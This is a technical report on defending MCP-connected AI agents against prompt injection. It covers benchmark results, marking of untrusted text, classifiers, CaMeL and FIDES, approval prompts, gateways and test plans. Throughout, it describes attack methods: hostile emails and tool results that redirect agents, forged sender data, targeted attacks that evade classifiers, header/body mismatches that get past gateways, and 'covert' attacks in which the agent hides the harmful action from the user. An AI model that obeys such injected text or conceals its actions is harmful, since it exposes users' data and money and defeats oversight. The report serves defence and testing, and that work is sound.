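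Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers the current generation of models on 17 benchmarks, with test items kept private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Fable 5 against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text after each failure.

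| Model | Attack | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Indirect, Gray Swan tracker | Up to 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Indirect, Gray Swan tracker | Up to 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Indirect, Gray Swan tracker | Up to 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect, OpenAI's own tests | 1 | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | The Space Lab |
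| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive, coding only | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The tracker's scores may not be comparable with the July scores, because Gray Swan has since moved to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark. But the gap between the leaders and Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, is too big for that to matter. An operator who hosts such a model can't assume it resists injection as well as a leading commercial one.

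The number of attempts matters as much as the reported success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 5, a 0.2% chance per attempt would give 3.0% over 15 attempts, a little above the 2.0% in the test. The difference is wider in an older result. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, while independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The attempts are evidently not independent, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail quickly.

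An attacker can also target many agents once each. If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 will. Real attackers could do better by choosing the attack that works best, since 0.2% is an average over many attacks.

A model's resistance to prompt injection also varies with the agent's task. VentureBeat compared two sets of results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A low attack success rate in coding is therefore little evidence of how well an agent resists attacks while browsing.

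PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark published in November 2026, tests long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate contradicts that. Long tasks are still worth testing separately because they give a model more text to read and more decisions to make.

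In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies used different tests. Anthropic reported results from outside benchmarks and its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected services. A buyer can compare two models only if somebody has run the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards.

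### Marking untrusted text

The host can also label text from outside by putting each tool result between special markers, inserting an unusual character between the words, or encoding the whole passage. It then tells the model not to follow instructions in the labeled text. Researchers at Microsoft, who call this spotlighting, reported in 2024 that it cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to below 2% in their tests on GPT models.

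Marking untrusted content takes little work and needs no new model, but the model can ignore the labels. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in an email to make the text after it look trusted. Using a new random marker for each request prevents this, but does not stop text that looks official. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

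A plain rule in the prompt helps even less. When Maloyan and Namiot told their models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of cross-server attacks fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

An MCP host knows which server returned a result, but it may not know who wrote each part. For example, a mail server's reply can contain a message from the user's manager next to one from a stranger. If the host labels the whole reply as untrusted, the model can't use that label to decide which message to believe. The server can help by returning each author's verified identity in a separate field, so that the host can label the messages individually.

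Even if every label were correct, the model could not determine from the labels which parts of a passage to use. In the bug report that Alice's agent read, the description of the fault and the advice to clear a table would have the same label.

### Classifiers that screen results

A classifier is a separate model that checks a tool result for signs of an attack before the main model reads it. If it finds any, the host can remove the text, add a warning or stop the task. The classifier has no tools, so hostile text can't make it take actions, but an attack it misses may still reach the main model.

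Anthropic's Auto Mode combines two such checks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that one scans incoming data for hidden instructions and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attacker has to get past both. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. Attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5 succeeded only 0.93% of the time without safeguards.

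That is the best result so far for browser agents, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20. Safeguards helped much less in the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6, where they reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

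An agent that resists every attack in a test can still be vulnerable to a targeted one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used Auto Mode by default since mid-August 2026. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested it on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample, according to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*.

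Rehberger's attack arranged the situation so that the model's reasonable steps led to harm, without asking it to do anything harmful. Strictly speaking, this is not prompt injection, because there was no instruction for the model to follow, and a classifier that looks for hidden instructions would find none. The sample is too small to support a precise rate, but nothing in the 720 earlier failed attacks suggested that this one would succeed.

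In 2025, EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because its email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and did not mention an AI assistant.

Making a classifier stricter produces more false alarms. If an agent reads 10,000 results a day, one of them hostile, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless results will raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Blocking every flagged result would interrupt legitimate work, and asking the user about each one would teach them to click "Allow" out of habit. The classifier also can't verify most of what it reads. An email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account may be true or false, and the wording may be the same either way.

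### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Most of these defences looked strong when their developers first tested them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports tests in which the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. The tests covered 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules), including trained models, marked prompts and classifiers. Adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero.

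The cause is that developers test against a fixed set of attacks, which contains only what people had thought of before the defence existed, and they may have adjusted the defence until it stopped those attacks. A real attacker starts from the finished defence and keeps changing the text until something works. Zou also says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security. In Gray Swan's contests, between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and then use it on another.

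A contest with many human attackers is closer to the real situation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the US and UK government institutes for AI security. Attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer, which is often all the user reads. In total, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 2026).

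The second condition matters for anyone who relies on noticing attacks. In the calendar example, the model could create the entry and then give Alice a good summary of her mail that doesn't mention the entry. The entry would still appear in the log of tool calls.

The 12 defences in the October 2025 result were mostly research prototypes, and the attackers could make many attempts, so the result does not mean that attacks on today's models succeed 90% of the time. Resistance to adaptive attacks has also improved, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 0.41% on a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's attacker can only use the kinds of attack it has learned. Gray Swan's benchmark is similarly limited, because people adapted its attacks to the models in its contests, and those attacks do not change for new models. These scores are useful for choosing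 between models, but they can't show that an agent is safe from someone who studies it.

### What the developers say

The Decoder reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to The Space Lab, Anthropic still calls it an active security problem because attackers adapt.

In March 2026 OpenAI compared prompt injection to social engineering, in which a fraudster persuades an employee to break the rules. A company can't train its staff to spot every lie, so it also limits what one deceived employee can do, for example by capping the refunds that a customer service worker may approve. OpenAI argues that agents should be designed with the same kind of limits. It is sceptical of filters that try to recognise hostile input, because recognising a well-made attack can be as hard as recognising a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

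One of OpenAI's measures is called Safe Url. Blockchain News describes how it detects when ChatGPT is about to send sensitive information from a conversation to a third party. The user then sees exactly what would leave and has to confirm, or else ChatGPT blocks the transfer. This check can work even when the model believes the attacker completely. It covers data leaving the conversation, though, and would not stop a misled agent from deleting a file. (The next section covers designs that contain a misled model.)

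OpenAI's position is close to the advice David C gave at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the evidence supports it. Training and screening are worth having because they have made successful attacks on the best models rare. But none of the three defences guarantees protection, so an operator who connects a mailbox to a payment tool should plan for a malicious email getting past them.

### Interactive panels

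MCP Apps, an official extension to the protocol since January 2026, lets a server show content directly to the user, rather than only through the model's answer. For example, a calendar server can display a calendar with clickable buttons inside the chat.

An MCP server can link one of its tools to a web page. When the model calls the tool, the host displays the page in a panel and passes the tool's result to the page. The page can then send the host requests to call other tools on the same server, open a link or add text to the conversation.

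The host runs the panel in a sandboxed frame, a browser feature that separates one page from another. The sandbox prevents several serious attacks:

- The panel can't read the host's page, including the rest of the conversation, or use the host's cookies and stored data.
- It can't connect to outside websites unless the server has declared them in advance. The host can refuse a declared site, and the default is no outside connections.
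- It has to send its requests through the host, which can log them and ask the user for approval.

A sandbox limits what the panel's code can reach, but a hostile server can still draw anything inside the panel's frame to deceive the user. It can copy the host's style, ask Alice to sign in again, and collect the password she types. The panel can then send the password to its own server as an argument in an ordinary tool call, without contacting an undeclared website. A panel can also show a button labelled "Show details" that deletes a booking.

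MCP Apps lets a server put data in a result for the panel alone, to keep details the model doesn't need out of its context. The model might therefore read that a flight costs £200 while the panel shows £120, and it may be unable to warn the user. A classifier that screens only the text going to the model would also miss the difference.

Hostile text can also enter the context through panels. A panel can ask the host to add a message to the conversation in the user's role, for instance after the user clicks a suggested reply. If the host does this without showing Alice the message, the model receives text from a server as if it were her own request, and a model trained to prioritize text by its source will give it too much weight. The host should show her the exact words and let her decide whether to send them.

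A legitimate server's panel can still run an attacker's script if the developer inserts untrusted text into the page as code, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. Suppose a help desk's panel displays support tickets this way. An outsider can file a ticket containing a script, which runs when Alice opens the panel. The sandbox keeps the script away from the host's page, but the script can still request any tool call that the panel could. The usual fix, treating the ticket as plain text, works here.

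Hosts can make deception harder by showing the server's name outside the panel, where the panel can't draw over it. They should also ask for passwords and approvals only in their own windows, and tell users that genuine requests appear only there. When a panel requests a tool call that changes something, the host's own dialog should show the tool and its arguments, so Alice can see that "Show details" would delete her booking.

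## Limiting what a misled agent can do

A confirmation dialog that the host draws keeps working after an attacker has fooled the model, because the model's output cannot change it. Any other control that ordinary code enforces outside the model can also keep working.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the reference monitor, an idea from the 1970s. A reference monitor is a piece of code that must check every access against a policy, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it checks each tool call the model requests before the call runs.

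### Permissions, destinations and separate agents

The simplest control is to give the agent only the tools its current task needs. Summarising unread mail needs only a tool that reads mail, so the host can withhold the calendar tool until Alice asks for something that uses it. An agent misled by the "Sandwich day" email then has no calendar tool to misuse. OAuth scopes are too coarse for this, and they usually outlast a single task.

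A system called Progent sets narrower rules, which can cover arguments as well as tools. A rule might allow payments only to the landlord's account. A language model writes the rules, and ordinary code checks each call against them. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, so that the rule-writing model might permit it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one hand-written template, and a stronger one might work. Using Progent took about 15 times as many model calls per task.

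Restricting where data can go helps even when a misled model tries to send it to an attacker. The operator blocks all outgoing connections from the agent and its local servers, then permits the few destinations they need. A firewall or proxy has to enforce these limits, since the agent may be able to change a setting in the host.

A list of permitted hosts is not enough when attackers can receive data through the same services. In the GitHub attack, the stolen salary data left through GitHub, and the fake Postmark package sent its blind copies through Postmark. The recipient is an argument of the tool call, so a second rule has to check it. For a tool that reads web pages, permitting only addresses the user typed is safer than permitting every page on an approved site, but the agent then can't follow links.

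Giving private data and untrusted text to separate agents removes the theft paths, as long as the agents exchange nothing. But most useful work needs some exchange, and two designs try to make it safe within one agent.

### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text can't change

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which uses two models. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions but never the tools' output. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot call tools.

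Suppose Alice tells her assistant to "send the report to the address in Anna's email". Going by the account of CaMeL that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the request would run like this:

1. The planning model writes a short Python program. It fetches Anna's latest email, has the quarantined model extract an address, opens the report and sends it to that address.
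2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores Anna's email in a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
4. Before calling the sending tool, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy. The policy can take into account where each argument came from and who may read it.

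If the email also contains an instruction to send the payroll file, nothing happens, because the program has no step for sending it. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

The guarantee depends on honest tool descriptions, since the planning model reads them before it writes the program. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a way to protect this step, in which the planner works out from the request alone what kinds of tool it needs and a separate stage matches these to the installed tools. The matching often failed in the paper's tests, so vetting descriptions is still the practical option.

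### Information-flow control: labels that decide where data may go

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent they built on this principle. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read the data.

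When the agent combines data, the result's label includes the restrictions from every source, and the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted. For example, if Alice, Anna and Ben may read a report, and Anna, Ben and Carl may read a spreadsheet, only Anna and Ben may read a summary of both.

In an ordinary agent, once an email from outside enters the context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks most further actions. FIDES therefore keeps the email's body in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner's context stays trusted, and the planner can choose its next step after each result without a complete plan in advance.

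For Alice's request, the planner fetches the email and has a quarantined model extract the address into a second variable, which inherits the untrusted label. The planner then tries to send the report to whatever address that variable contains. Costa and colleagues' policy for a messaging tool fits this case. It requires both the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allows the message text to be untrusted. The decision is trusted because it came from Alice's request, but the recipient is not, so the report is not sent. A separate confidentiality rule can require every recipient to be on the report's list of readers.

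Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's reply to "yes" or "no", and a policy can then allow the planner to act on it. A one-word reply can't carry an instruction, but an attacker can still influence whether it is "yes" or "no".

The agent's decisions can also leak information. If it writes to a supplier only when a confidential report shows a loss, the supplier can infer the loss from receiving a message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES deliberately does not track this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues accept it because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly every visible action after the agent has read something private. CaMeL's developers demonstrated leaks in their own system, including one in which an attacker triggers an error to learn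 something about hidden data.

### Why the attacker may still choose the address

Alice had the agent take the address from an email, so anyone who controls that part of the email can choose the address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes two ways an injection can succeed against a fixed plan. The agent can make a call that the plan doesn't contain, or the attacker can corrupt a value that the plan uses. CaMeL's fixed program prevents the first, but an attacker can do the second without any hostile instruction, by putting a wrong address where a real one would plausibly appear.

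An attacker can succeed without breaking into Anna's account. Anna might forward a conversation that contains a stranger's contact details, and the quarantined model might pick those. A stranger can also write an email whose body imitates a separate message from Anna. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that both ChatGPT and Claude, connected to email tools, named the wrong sender when an attacker did this. A program that selects Anna's messages by the mail server's own sender field is harder to fool than one that asks a model who sent each one.

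The result depends on the policy that the developer adds to the plan.

| What the email contains | Fixed plan, no policy | Recipient must come from a trusted source | Recipient must already have access to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to send the payroll file too | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| An attacker's address | Report goes to the attacker | Blocked | Blocked |
| The address of a colleague who may read the report, but whom Anna didn't name | Report goes to the wrong colleague | Blocked | Report goes to the wrong colleague |
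| A genuine new address for Anna | Sent | Blocked | Blocked until someone grants access |

Any rule based on where an address came from treats the second and fourth rows alike, because both addresses are new and both arrived in the body of an email. The system needs information from another source, such as Alice's contacts. If Alice meant the address Anna wrote from, FIDES could label the mail server's verified sender field as trusted. If Anna typed a new address in her message, Alice has to confirm it.

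Neither design guarantees that the content the agent sends is correct. If Alice had asked for a summary of the email, hostile text in the email could have made the quarantined model write a false summary, and the agent would have sent it to the correct person.

### When data passes to another agent or another day

Protecting each agent in a group with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three protected agents: one that assigned work, one that read a database and one that sent notifications. The user asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

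The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hostile instruction in the request and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data out.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into two parts. One holds instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the other holds data, which is hidden from it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's result. MCP has no such division for ordinary tools. A developer who offers an agent as an MCP tool could define separate parameters for instructions and data, but software on both sides would have to enforce the separation.

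Stored data raises the same problem. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an account number that an attacker supplied. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Their design stores each result with its original label, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday. Later planners see only a description of the result.

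### What the protection costs

Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts.

| Design | Attack success, without and with | Tasks completed, without and with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, its developers' figures | No successes with it, among attacks it is meant to stop | 84%, 77% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| FIDES | 152 successful attacks, 0 | 84%, 50% | Costa and colleagues |
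| CaMeL in strict mode, against forged data | 49.1%, 0% | 86.5%, 36.5% | *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* |
| SPA's label checks | 0% with them | 53.0%, 29.0% | Girrens and Wang |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9%, 0.0% | About 25 points lower, on a different benchmark | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Progent, small model | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45.2%, 27.1% (under attack) | Narisetty and colleagues |

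The FIDES completion rates are averages over the four kinds of account. The results in each row come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. For SPA, "without" means the same fixed plan with the label checks switched off, which is why its baseline is so low.

The third row is the most relevant to Alice's request because it covers attacks that forged data without giving the model new instructions. Undefended GPT-5.2 followed hostile instructions in only 0.2% of tests but accepted forged data in 49.1%. With no policy, CaMeL's separation of the two models still let through 25.0% of the forgeries. The normal policy mode let through only slightly fewer, 23.1%, because a bug dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. Only strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data influences decisions, stopped all of them, but it completed fewer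 than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

Multi-CaMeL's 0.0% attack success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all security policies, so they tested whether the plan stayed fixed, not whether an attacker could choose a value in it. Ordinary CaMeL had already cut the rate to 0.2%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. An attacker who adapted to the defence might do better against any of these systems.

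The tasks are lost mostly because many requests, such as paying the bill in a file, require the agent to act on outside data, which strict rules forbid. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of steps depended on what the tools returned in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. An operator can sort a sample of real requests the same way before deciding whether strict labels would block too many of them.

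On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered individual agents' task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's planner has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, which many MCP servers don't supply. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens in its developers' tests, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight defences.

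For an agent that handles payments or confidential files, losing some automation is usually better than losing the money or the files. A sensible compromise is to apply strict rules to a few dangerous arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, and leave harmless calls unrestricted.

### Asking the user

When a rule blocks a call that may be legitimate, the host can ask the user whether to allow it. Hosts usually handle Alice's request this way, but the attack then depends on deceiving Alice rather than the model.

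User approval fails as a safeguard if the user relies on the same false information as the model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes an attack in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each requested approval before merging a malicious change into a software project. The attacker had misled the model into acting as if it had already examined a harmless change, so the reasoning shown next to the approval button made the merge look safe. A developer could have caught this by opening the change itself, but the agent was supposed to save the developer that work.

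An automated reviewer can mislead people as well. In the same study, a model that checks an agent's actions referred 14 of 108 forged-data attacks to a human. It gave the right reason in one case and an unrelated reason in the other 13.

The host should therefore build the prompt from the call it is about to make. For Alice's report, the prompt should show the full address, the file name and the fact that Anna has never used this address. It should also show where the address came from, for example "found in the text of an email received today". An ordinary host may not record this, but CaMeL and FIDES already do. Alice can then check with Anna by phone, where the attacker's email can't influence the answer.

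Servers can also ask for confirmation during a call. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase mentions using this to show the price of a new project before creating it and to check before a query deletes data. The server has direct access to these facts, but it has to rely on the host to put the question to a person.

Users tire of approval prompts because nearly every request is legitimate. Someone who sees 50 prompts each working day sees about 12,500 a year. If one of them is an attack, clicking "Allow" without reading gives the right result the other 12,499 times, and each careful reading takes time with no visible benefit.

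There is little evidence on how people respond to approval requests. Narisetty and colleagues and Costa and colleagues both name approval fatigue as a weakness, but neither group measured approval rates. A high overall rate would be weak evidence of fatigue, since most calls deserve approval. It would be more useful to measure the share of harmful calls that users refuse after weeks of harmless ones. Narisetty and colleagues propose at least counting how often each defence triggers an approval request.

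Approving a policy once reduces the number of approval prompts. Alice could approve a rule for the whole task that allows the agent only to read Anna's messages, open this one report and send one email to an address at Anna's company. Code then enforces the rule on every call. She decides once, before the agent has read anything hostile. In an organisation, a specialist can write the rule for everybody.

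An attacker can still do anything the policy permits. If Alice allows any address at Anna's company, the attacker can send the report to the wrong person there. A policy should also expire when a tool's definition changes, since the NSA warns that approved servers can often gain new capabilities without being approved again. If the model is allowed to widen the policy during a task, hostile text may cause it to do so.

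Policies suit routine work, but individual approval is better for actions that are hard to reverse or that depend on a fact only the user knows. In Alice's case, a policy could cover reading the email and opening the report. The agent would then ask her only about the address, and she is more likely to read a single question than the fourth in a row.

### What a gateway can check

An organisation can also place an MCP gateway between its hosts and the servers they use to limit each principal to certain tools, log every call and block unapproved servers. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that gateways must check every call, rather than only the start of a connection, because the protocol no longer has sessions.

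The gateway receives the access token, tool name, arguments and result of each tool call that passes through it, but not the conversation in which Alice made her request. Calls to local stdio servers and the host's built-in tools bypass the gateway unless the organisation routes them through it.

The July 2026 version makes some of this traffic easier to check. A Streamable HTTP request must now repeat its method in the `Mcp-Method` header, and a tool call must also repeat the tool's name in `Mcp-Name`. Servers can mark other parameters, such as a region or a customer account, so that they are copied into headers too. The gateway can then allow or refuse a call without reading the request body.

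An attacker with their own client can exploit this by putting different values in the header and the body. For example, the header might name the harmless tool `search` while the body names `delete_records`. If the gateway approves the request based on the header and the server runs the body, the attacker has bypassed the gateway. Researchers Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the network company Akamai warned about this in *The New MCP Specification* before the release.

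The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers requires every server or gateway that processes the body to reject requests whose headers don't match it. Servers answer with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. The proposal originally used -32001, so a monitoring rule based on the old text would miss these errors.

A gateway that reads only headers depends on the server behind it to check that they match the request body. According to Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, a gateway can always safely refuse a call because of its header, since a false header would make the request invalid anyway, but it should read the body before allowing a sensitive call. The body also contains arguments that the headers leave out. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that headers include only the arguments the server designates. In the foundation's database example, the headers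 show the region but not the query.

Gateways that rely on headers also need to handle three special cases:

- **Older protocol versions.** These don't require the headers to match the body. The gateway should reject a request that gives an older version or none.
- **Encoded values.** A client can write a header value in Base64, a way of representing text with a limited set of characters. The gateway has to decode the value first, or a forbidden account name could pass in encoded form.
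- **Missing parameter headers.** A client that has never fetched a tool's definition may leave them out. If a rule depends on the customer account, the gateway should refuse a call without that header or look for the account in the body.

A matching header does not prove that the request is authorized. Hostile text may have influenced the model's choice of customer account, so the gateway or server must check that the principal has access to it. Every proxy and logging system along the way can read the headers, so developers should never mark passwords or personal data for copying into them.

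The same caution applies to `_meta`, the part of the body in which a client gives its name and version. Clients can add their own unsigned fields. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that adds `"authenticated": true` and the tenant name "admin". A gateway that trusted these fields would grant the client administrator access, so it should take the principal only from a validated access token. The client's name may be useful in a log, but the gateway shouldn't use it to grant permissions.

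Suppose the gateway does all this correctly and the attacker has put an address in Anna's email. Alice's agent asks to send the report to that address. The headers match the body, the token is Alice's, she is allowed to use the sending tool, and the address is valid. The gateway therefore passes the call, even though Alice didn't want the report sent there.

A gateway could compare calls with earlier results and detect that the address first appeared in an email. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that a layer that monitors only the tools' inputs and outputs can't trace how the model turned hostile text into an argument. For instance, the email might spell the address out in words, and a search for matching text would find nothing. Without protocol sessions, the gateway also has to work out which calls belong to the same task.

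The host is better placed to judge what the user wanted, because it can see the task as well as the tools. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) calls it the last programmable control point before a tool call, but finds that existing defences concentrate on the tools and leave the host poorly protected.

Gateways are most useful for rules that apply regardless of what the user wanted. If Alice's company never sends reports outside its own domain, the gateway can block the attacker's address without any information about Anna. It would still allow the call if the attacker had chosen the address of the wrong colleague.

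## Testing the defences and responding to an attack

One test message is enough to show whether a rule that blocks email to outside addresses works. Testing can only estimate how often a model will try to send such an email after reading instructions to do so on a web page. An operator needs both kinds of test, because an agent may resist 99% of hostile emails while one of its servers accepts anyone's token.

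Most of this testing falls to the operator. Kale argues that the July 2026 version moved enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

### Tests with a definite answer

Most of these tests need two user accounts and some dummy data, but no language model.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Present user A's state handle (version 2026-07-28) or session ID (up to 2025-11-25) with user B's token | The server refuses, with the same error as for an ID that doesn't exist |
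| Present a valid token that the login service issued for a different service | The server refuses |
| Use a handle after its expiry time | The server refuses |
| Change one word in an approved tool's description | The host withholds the tool until the user approves the change |
| Name a harmless tool in the header and a destructive one in the body (2026-07-28) | The server answers with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020 |
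| Have the agent add a server to its own configuration | The file stays the same and the new command doesn't run |
| Contact an unlisted address from inside a server's sandbox | The connection fails |
| Start a pinned server many times | Its installed packages always match the list from installation day |

The tester should also check that user A's token still works with A's handle, because a server that rejects every request would pass the first three tests.

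The last test catches changes in a server's dependencies, which are easy to miss when its configuration stays the same. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server in the lab of the security company Corelight that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. The configuration named an exact release, but the launcher ignored the project's lock file, which fixes the version and hash of every dependency. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including its cryptography library.

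Corelight then installed five servers once from their lock files and launched them directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, their packages always matched the original list. But servers frozen this way miss security fixes. When Corelight froze one of them, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day. Someone therefore has to check frozen servers for known flaws, as Corelight's James Lagermann does every night for the servers he maintains.

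The changed-description test also does not cover components that are malicious from the start. *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that 82% of the suspicious software components OX Security examined between July and October 2026 were malicious in the first version the company observed. A host that detects every change would have missed these because it would have had no clean version for comparison.

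A pass also applies only to the versions and settings tested. The flaw that sent answers to the wrong client came back in a newer package of the TypeScript kit, so the tests need to run again after each update. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* provides a longer list of 191 testable requirements, with chapters on MCP and logging. OWASP, which publishes widely used web security standards, sorts the requirements into three levels and recommends at least the second for most production systems.

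### Tests that give only a rate

These tests need the real model and host, connected to dummy accounts that contain planted secrets.

| What to try | What to count | Example of a pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a tool result, with a separate test for each attacker goal | Runs in which the agent requests the harmful call | No successes in 300 runs for each serious goal |
| The same goals, with an attacker who revises the text after each failure | Goals reached within 100 attempts | Code outside the model blocks every serious action |
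| Forged data without an instruction, such as a false sender | Runs in which the agent uses the false value | The host blocks each resulting payment or message, or asks the user |
| Normal tasks, with the defences on and off | Tasks completed | The loss stays within a limit set before the test |
| Harmful approval requests mixed with harmless ones | Harmful requests that users refuse | Users refuse at least an agreed share after weeks of normal use |

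The operator should set the limits before seeing the results. It also helps to record separately how often the model requests a harmful call and how often the call goes through. If the model requests a forbidden payment in 3% of runs and a policy blocks all of them, the policy is working, but it is the payment tool's only protection.

Testers should use the agent's tool calls to judge whether an attack succeeded. The final answer may give no sign of the attack, so a tester who read only that could count a successful attack as a failure. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls such a hidden success a covert success and finds that it depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after following the injected text. An attack designed to make agents return to the task had the highest covert success rate on all four models tested.

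Small tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. In an experiment on GPT-4o-mini, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varied which tool call returned the hostile text. The attack worked in 12 of 20 runs when the text came from the first call, in 2 of 20 for the third and in none of 20 for the fourth. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the fourth call's success rate extends to 16.1%, so that position may be no safer than the third. The first pass condition requires 300 runs because, if the true success rate were 1%, that many runs would produce no successes only about one time in 20.

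### How to read an attack success rate

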